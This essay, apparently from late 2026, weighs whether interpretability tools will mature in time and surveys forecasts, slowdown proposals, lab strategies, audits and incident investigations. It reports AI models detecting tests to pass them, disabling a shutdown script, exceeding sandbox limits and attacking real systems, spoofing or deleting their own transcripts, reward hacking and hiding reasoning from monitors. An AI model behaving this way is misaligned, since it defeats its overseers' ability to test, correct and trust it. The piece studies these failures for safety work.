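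The argument from complexity is that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp may have to fit in less than a kilobyte. That would mean compressing the model about a billion times. If a description that short captured what the model does, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. The compression loses the long tail of unusual cases, and AI Frontiers points out that the risks often lie in these cases.

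If this is right, a complete explanation that people can grasp will never arrive, so $T_{\text{ready}}$ is infinite and no slowdown would help. But most uses don't require anyone to understand a whole model at once. The path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" fits in a sentence, and a team can look up further details when it needs them. Complexity becomes a problem again when a team wants to be certain of such an explanation, because it then has to rule out that some other part of the model would override the path in an unusual case. The argument from complexity is therefore good evidence that interpretability can't provide guarantees, but much weaker evidence that it can't be used for diagnosis.

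Hendrycks and his co-author also think that some ways of reading a model's internals already work. They favour representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using it look for patterns across many neurons, then strengthen or suppress them without first explaining the underlying mechanism. Probes and steering directions are tools of this kind. So even these critics would probably accept that interpretability, broadly defined, is ready in time for its easier uses.

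Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity in 2025, doubted that interpretability would become highly reliable in time for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Nanda suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. Nanda had once seen interpretability as the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but came to think its problems were as deep as those of behavioural testing. The tools leave errors that nobody can interpret, and a team that finds no sign of deception can't tell whether it has missed something. A model might also learn to hide its thoughts from the tools.

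Nanda held this view tentatively and with one large exception. AI systems short of superintelligence might do the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research, and he did not feel able to forecast what they would find. He also thought the methods were worth developing as one safeguard among several, especially for the first very powerful systems, which should be easier to control than superintelligence.

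When a developer combines safeguards, how good an interpretability tool must be depends heavily on the target detection rate. Suppose behavioural tests catch 90% of dangerous models. An interpretability tool that catches 70% of the rest raises the total to 97%, but reaching 99.9% would require a tool that catches 99% of the rest. A developer might have the first tool years before the second. Even the first could be hard to build, because a model that hides well enough to pass the behavioural tests may also be unusually hard to catch by examining its internals.

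### Reasons to expect success

Leo Gao of OpenAI is first author of the papers on GPT-4's dictionary and on weight-sparse models. Writing personally in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues that the field should still pursue its most demanding goal, understanding neural networks fully, and rejects claims that this programme is dead. Gao's evidence is that researchers keep finding circuits that are both simpler and more faithful to what the model does. Gao expects understanding the mechanism to make it much easier to work out what is happening when a model misbehaves.

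Gao's case is a reason to think the work is progressing, but it doesn't show how fast. The weight-sparse models that supply some of the best circuits are still tiny. Without an estimate of how quickly the method can move to larger models, the case is compatible with success in either 2030 or 2060.

Eric Ho of Goodfire believes the tools can be ready before companies widely deploy superintelligent models. Ho gives several reasons. Models seem to organise what they learn in ways people can recognise. Goodfire found, for example, that the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, reveal where a species sits on the tree of life. Researchers can also measure every part of a network and repeat any experiment, which biologists can't do with a living cell. AI models can take over the tedious parts of the work. And the field is young and tiny, while other areas of AI, such as computer vision,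 advanced rapidly within a few years once people invested in them.

The first two reasons suggest that the problem is solvable, and the others concern how soon it might be solved. The comparison with computer vision is the weakest reason. Researchers in that field could test a new idea within hours on shared benchmarks. Interpretability still lacks an agreed test of whether an explanation is right, so adding researchers may not speed up progress as much. Ho calls the timeline uncertain and says that success is not guaranteed.

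The Stanford linguist and computer scientist Christopher Potts responds to the sceptics' claims one at a time in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He answers the complexity argument by saying that people designed and built neural networks as closed, deterministic systems, so they should be easier to understand than living things. He also disputes the claim that the research has produced nothing useful, saying that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model.

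Potts largely agrees with the sceptics about safety, and wrote in August 2025 that interpretability still had no safety success story. Earlier that year, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering towards users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part.

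It now has something close to one, because natural language autoencoders helped to explain Claude's unwanted replies in Russian, a problem nobody had planted. The problem was hardly dangerous, though, and people had again noticed it from the model's behaviour, so the tool helped to diagnose it rather than discover it.

Potts also says that someone responsible for a model's safety should rely in the near term on large, diverse teams of people and AIs that try to make the model misbehave, while investing in interpretability for when such tests start to fail, which he considers inevitable. This division of effort is sensible, but it requires interpretability to mature before the tests fail. Hubinger already finds alignment audits getting harder, so there may be less time than there seemed to be in 2025.

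### The forecasts in December 2026

The table lists the forecasts that are specific enough to check and compares them with the situation in December 2026. The first four come from Amodei's April 2025 essay and the fifth from one he published in January 2026.

| Forecast or goal | Due | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | 2026 or 2027 at the earliest | Not here yet, though many insiders think it is close |
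| American lead over China of one or two years, given well-enforced export controls | When powerful AI is near | Rarely more than 6–12 months |
| Interpretability reliably detects most model problems | 2027 | Not yet due, and no published result comes close |
| "MRI for AI" | 2030 to 2035 | Not yet due |
| AI autonomously builds the next generation of AI | 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due |

The capability forecasts are holding up well. Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* put AI that builds its own successor perhaps one to two years away. In September 2026, he reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation. In November he wrote that AI couldn't yet build its successor without people but might be able to soon.

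The 2027 goal is harder to judge because Amodei never defined "reliably" or said how to count "most" problems. If "by 2027" means before the year begins, Anthropic has less than a month left and will almost certainly miss the goal. If it means by the end of the year, about 13 months remain. The best result in the AuditBench comparison was 58%, on planted behaviours and with a tool that didn't look inside the model. The agent was a small model, so a stronger one would probably do better. Reaching the goal by the end of 2027 would require faster progress than the field has shown so far.

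Developers may also need these methods before any "country of geniuses" exists. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Counting from September 2026, that would be between March and September 2027. A tool that helped developers find such tendencies during training would have to be ready by then, even if superintelligence were still decades away.

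The positions without dates are much harder to check. Nobody has built safeguards that meet the standard of reliability Nanda suggested, but few people expected them by now. Ho's prediction will remain untested until companies are about to deploy superintelligent models widely. These views have influenced how people think about the race, but as of December 2026 it isn't possible to tell which of them is right.

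### Forecasters who disagree about capabilities

The researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo compared their expectations on a podcast in November 2026. They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, according to Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil put it at around 20%, and Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put it above 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

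Other forecasts fall between or beyond these. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the discussion, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to a round-up in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

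These forecasts concern different events, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they show how much the verdict on interpretability depends on whose AI timeline is used. If Amodei's MRI arrives between 2030 and 2035, it would be three to eight years late for Kokotajlo's superintelligence, up to five years late for a superintelligence that arrived in 2030, and five to ten years early for full automation in 2040.

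The gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts matters less when they are compared as probabilities rather than as single dates. If the MRI arrives in 2030 at the earliest, and is needed by the time AI is better than any expert, Erdil's forecast implies at least a 20% chance that it comes too late, and Kokotajlo's implies more than 50%. Both risks are high enough to justify spending heavily on interpretability and on other safeguards that might be ready sooner. Patel reports that the two agreed on much of this, including that the world needs a plan in either case.

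Interpretability methods could mature too late even if full automation is far off, because systems well short of it can already cause serious security incidents. Someone who accepts Erdil's median could still think that the methods won't be ready in time for the agents of 2027.

### Slowing the other side of the race

Slower progress in capabilities would give interpretability more time to mature by making $T_{\text{need}}$ later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. According to the summary in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, the time would go to interpretability, alignment, testing, and the careful running of training and monitoring.

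Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak to show the behaviours that researchers now worry about. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. The comparison overstates the problem for interpretability, since researchers developed sparse autoencoders on tiny models and then applied them to large ones. But a researcher who wants to know how an agent decides to deceive someone needs an agent that can deceive, so an extra year of research would probably help more now than it would have in 2023.

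In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, as Amodei explained in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

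The delay gives the field as a whole much less extra time. The AI Futures Project estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. If each satisfying explanation takes four to eight hours, one researcher could explain two to six short prompts in those two to three days.

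The delay may still help Anthropic's own interpretability team more than this estimate suggests. The estimate is about when dangerous capabilities arrive, but the team also has to keep up with each new model. The team now has at least six more weeks before another pretraining run starts, which would produce a model whose features it would have to find again.

Amodei's other proposal, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, would have a larger effect. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The table gives estimates from Lifland for the first two milestones and from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, for superintelligence.

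| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

These estimates assume that developers apply the wait to every new model, so the total delay can exceed a single wait. It stays modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. By these estimates, a 60-day wait would gain about a third of the shorter period that Amodei hoped for.

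The waiting period could also give interpretability teams up to three months with the best model before capabilities teams can use it. As Amodei words it, the rule bars developers from using a new model to advance capabilities, but not from using it for safety research. A general slowdown would help interpretability less, because it would also delay the AI systems that assist with that research.

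The length of slowdown needed depends on how much understanding is required. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland and colleagues want high confidence that a superintelligent system is aligned before anyone builds it. They think this would take many years of slowdown, even with AI systems speeding up safety research. They favour pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Much of their disagreement with Amodei is about how long it will take to reach sufficient understanding.

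Some people who are optimistic about interpretability also support a slowdown. Gao, who thinks full understanding is worth pursuing, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Gao had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories warned that capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace progress, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

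Without such tools, a country can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Slowing down for that long might be enough if a method would otherwise be a few months late. Waiting for a method that is several years late would require an agreement that includes China.

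## What laboratories now do with the methods in the time available

Two leading interpretability teams now concentrate on safety problems they can study in current models, without waiting for AI development to slow. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026.

### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

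*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues, sets out the new approach. A project starts from a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping future models from behaving well only because they think they are in a test. Researchers cannot study future models yet, so they choose a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. They start with the methods that take the least effort, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probes. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working.

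A badly chosen proxy task can mislead researchers. Smith and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

The team concluded from its own work with sparse autoencoders that proxy tasks were necessary. It spent much of 2024 on the autoencoders and judged its progress by how accurately a dictionary could reconstruct activations with few features. Nobody knew how low the error had to be before a dictionary became useful. Smith and colleagues now think they could have progressed much faster with proxy tasks. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, admits to having learned little in the first half of that year.

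Results on proxy tasks were clearer. The researchers had predicted that a probe built on a few dictionary features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Dictionaries were good for finding explanations that nobody had thought of, but probes and steering worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team therefore gave dictionaries a lower priority but did not abandon them, since McDougall and Conmy, who co-wrote the post, also worked on Gemma Scope 2.

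On this account, progress was slow in 2024 partly because the measure of success was poor, and more compute or staff would not have fixed that.

Simple methods are enough for some problems, as one of the team's later investigations showed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer environment that would shut it down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The more elaborate methods for examining internals were expensive to apply to a frontier model, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to prioritise finishing the task or allowing the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

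### Anthropic's 18-month horizon

Written reasoning may become a less convenient source of explanations. Lindsey reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic has a similar concern about its own models. This is one reason Anthropic changed its strategy. Another is that real incidents now need explaining, and the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

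Anthropic's team now prioritises catching misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

The medium-term work should help within 6 to 18 months. At the current rate, the frontier advances in 18 months by slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so a project that takes that long has to produce something that works on models quite unlike those it started with. It would also finish in June 2028, too late for Amodei's 2027 goal.

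### Which reasons concern pace

| Reason for the change | Team | Connection with pace |
|---|---|---|
| Near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach | Google DeepMind | Direct: the methods may be late |
| Human-level general AI may arrive fairly soon | Google DeepMind | Direct: the deadline may be close |
| Most techniques struggle with large models that act as agents and reason at length | Google DeepMind | Direct: the models have changed faster than the tools |
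| Current models show behaviour that researchers could previously only imagine | Google DeepMind | In interpretability's favour: there is more to study |
| Dictionaries lose to simpler methods on known concepts | Google DeepMind | None: this is about quality |
| Models may reveal less in their outputs and written reasoning | Anthropic | Direct: an easier safeguard is weakening |
| Real incidents need explaining | Anthropic | Direct: the need has arrived |

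The pace argument is clearly part of both decisions, but Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind think the strongest argument for their approach is that it seems likely to have the most impact. They can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time and investment. Anthropic's reasons in the table are about how soon safety work needs interpretability, and someone could accept them and still believe that full understanding is achievable.

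The two decisions are not fully independent evidence that the old goal was too slow, because Lindsey and several Anthropic colleagues commented on drafts of the Google DeepMind post and the two teams had discussed their methods.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Nanda cites one result from Anthropic as a good example of the new approach, as do Smith and colleagues. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the measured rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

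Lindsey's team looked for the direction that represents being tested. As Nanda describes it, the researchers compared the activations for a prompt like "you're in a test" with those for one like "you are talking to a real user". They then subtracted the difference while the model took the tests again. With $h$ for an activation, and $\alpha$ for a number that sets the strength of the change,

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}})$$

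The measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to roughly 8%. The true rate might have been higher, because the steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, or lower, because steering can disturb other behaviour. The 8% is therefore strong evidence that the 0% was unreliable, but weaker evidence of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave with real users.

For the pace argument, steering's most important feature is that it takes little work. A team can find a new direction for each model version almost immediately, and most of the work is rerunning the tests. Sparse autoencoders, which had received far more research effort, did no better at this task.

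The method depended on someone suspecting that the perfect score was false and guessing why. If the model had passed for a reason nobody thought of, there would have been no pair of prompts to compare.

Natural language autoencoders don't require such a guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. An auditor who relied on the model's written reasoning would have counted those cases as ordinary good behaviour.

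Researchers will probably need to steer away test awareness again. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested. They may have attacked less because Anthropic had improved them, because they recognised the test, or both.

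### Monitoring and incident investigations

Interpretability has also moved from audits into routine monitoring. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes are now the first layer of the system that monitors the company's internal use of its models. Probes suit this layer because they take little compute to run. The later layers are an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, and people respond to what these find.

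Goodfire built probes for a more specific problem, reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Its researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies this cheating and designed the probes to detect it in real time. They published the work in September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That is fast enough to be useful for models of the same generation.

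Explaining incidents after the fact has taken longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Whether the models made an honest error depends partly on whether they realised the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence of this and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.

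Anthropic found the incidents by searching text. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, which it disclosed on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts with a simple filter and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. The review found no further cases of similar or worse severity. The full assessment came out on 9 September, 41 days after the first disclosure.

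The investigation of the incident at the UK AI Security Institute took about twice as long. The institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, 80 days later. Lindsey lists both investigations among those the interpretability team has invested in significantly.

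These periods include writing, review and coordination with other organisations, so they are upper limits on the time the analysis took. They are still relevant, because a developer has to complete all those steps before it can publish an explanation. Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5 while the model was still current, but only 17 days before announcing Mythos 5.2.

### The breach nobody examined from inside

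The investigation of the Hugging Face breach contrasts with these successes. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) found no mention of activations, interpretability or mechanistic analysis in either METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page report. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board.

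The transcripts were imperfect evidence, because the agents had researched how to spoof, edit or delete them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful spoofing, all of it small in scale, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts. METR also couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

After an incident, an investigator can recompute the model's activations by running the original transcript through the same model. The weights and the exact text determine the activations, so the results closely match the originals. Without the model, the investigator can't do this, and a doctored transcript would produce activations for the wrong text. Developers that want to use interpretability in investigations therefore need to keep the weights of their research models and protect the original logs from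 the agents.

According to OpenAI's report, the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running at the time. Its absence was a more obvious gap in this case than the lack of better interpretability. Henry nevertheless attributes the lack of internal analysis partly to immature tools. That is plausible, because the agents acted over long periods in a complicated environment, and Smith and colleagues say most techniques struggle in that setting.

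### Whether the new strategy concedes the argument

Two of the best-equipped teams in the field largely concede the pace argument in their new strategies, at least for the goal of explaining a whole model. Both now give priority to other work, and Smith and colleagues cite how far there is still to go and the possibility of short timelines.

Cammarata, who thinks most neurons are readable as they are, disputes the premise behind this retreat. If Cammarata is right, researchers could progress faster by having many AI agents run experiments on the neurons, and the poor return on sparse autoencoders is little evidence of how soon full understanding could arrive.

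For narrower goals, the record is good evidence against the pace argument. Anthropic used steering and natural language autoencoders on commercial models before release, when the results could still affect the release decision. OpenAI routinely runs probes on current models. None of this required a complete dictionary or an explanation of the whole network.

But we know of these successes mostly from the companies' own accounts, and a company is more likely to describe an audit in which interpretability helped than one in which it found nothing. The accounts also show only the problems that the tools caught. A team could run its probes and steering tests on time for every release and still miss a problem in each model that those methods don't cover.

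### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, who researches a theory of agency, commented on the Google DeepMind post that this style of planning could prevent important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have had an even harder time if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. He worried that much of AI safety had stopped trying to understand intelligence at a fundamental level, and wrote that "everyone sure seems to have given up". He aimed this criticism mainly at other parts of the field, and considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than many of them.

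Others replied that they hadn't given up. They believed that partial methods could substantially reduce risk even if no single method would solve the problem, and one pointed out that most progress is incremental. Someone questioned whether curiosity was a safe guide, since it had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand cognition, but that the field had later put this aside to improve scores that were easier to measure.

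That answer also counts against proxy tasks, because their scores are easy to measure too. Smith and colleagues accept part of the objection. They say the most valuable insights might come from undirected research, and some of the field should pursue it. But they expect it to make up a larger share of research than its value justifies, because many researchers enjoy it most.

The Sonnet 4.5 result doesn't settle the dispute. Smith and colleagues use it to argue for proxy tasks, but they also report that Lindsey, whose team produced it, finds objective tasks useful mainly for checking a result at the end. During the research, the team tries many things and follows its curiosity.

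How much fundamental research the field should do depends partly on how soon dangerous systems could arrive. If they are two years away, a partial method that works next year is more useful than a theory that takes ten years, but neglecting the theory could be a serious mistake if they are 15 years away. Forecasts cover that whole range, so it makes sense for some researchers to keep working on full understanding even if most do not.

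### METR's review and the time remaining

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives some indication of how much safety already depends on partial methods. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models as low. Its reasons include that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that Anthropic's assessments would probably have revealed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive problems.

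The report lists several ways this argument could fail. Models might be better at hiding capabilities than Anthropic believes, might recognise tests more often, or might be misaligned only in situations that are hard to find. Better interpretability could help with all three. A fourth possibility, that capabilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow, would be harder to address by studying existing models.

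Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

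The review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They argued that the evidence couldn't rule out dangerous misalignment with confidence, though they did not find that the models were dangerously misaligned.

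If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capability, the assurance weakens as they improve, even if their alignment stays the same. Between July and November 2026, the best score on Epoch's index rose by as much as it would in about ten months at the recent average rate. The index measures general ability, not how close a model is to being able to cause a catastrophe, but the rise does show that the July assessment quickly became dated.

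METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), suggests that the margin was already small in one area. METR, which had extensive access to non-public data, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Models that can speed up AI research also shorten the time until their successors no longer have the weaknesses that Anthropic's confidence depends on, so Anthropic may have less time than its risk rating suggests to find another basis for confidence.
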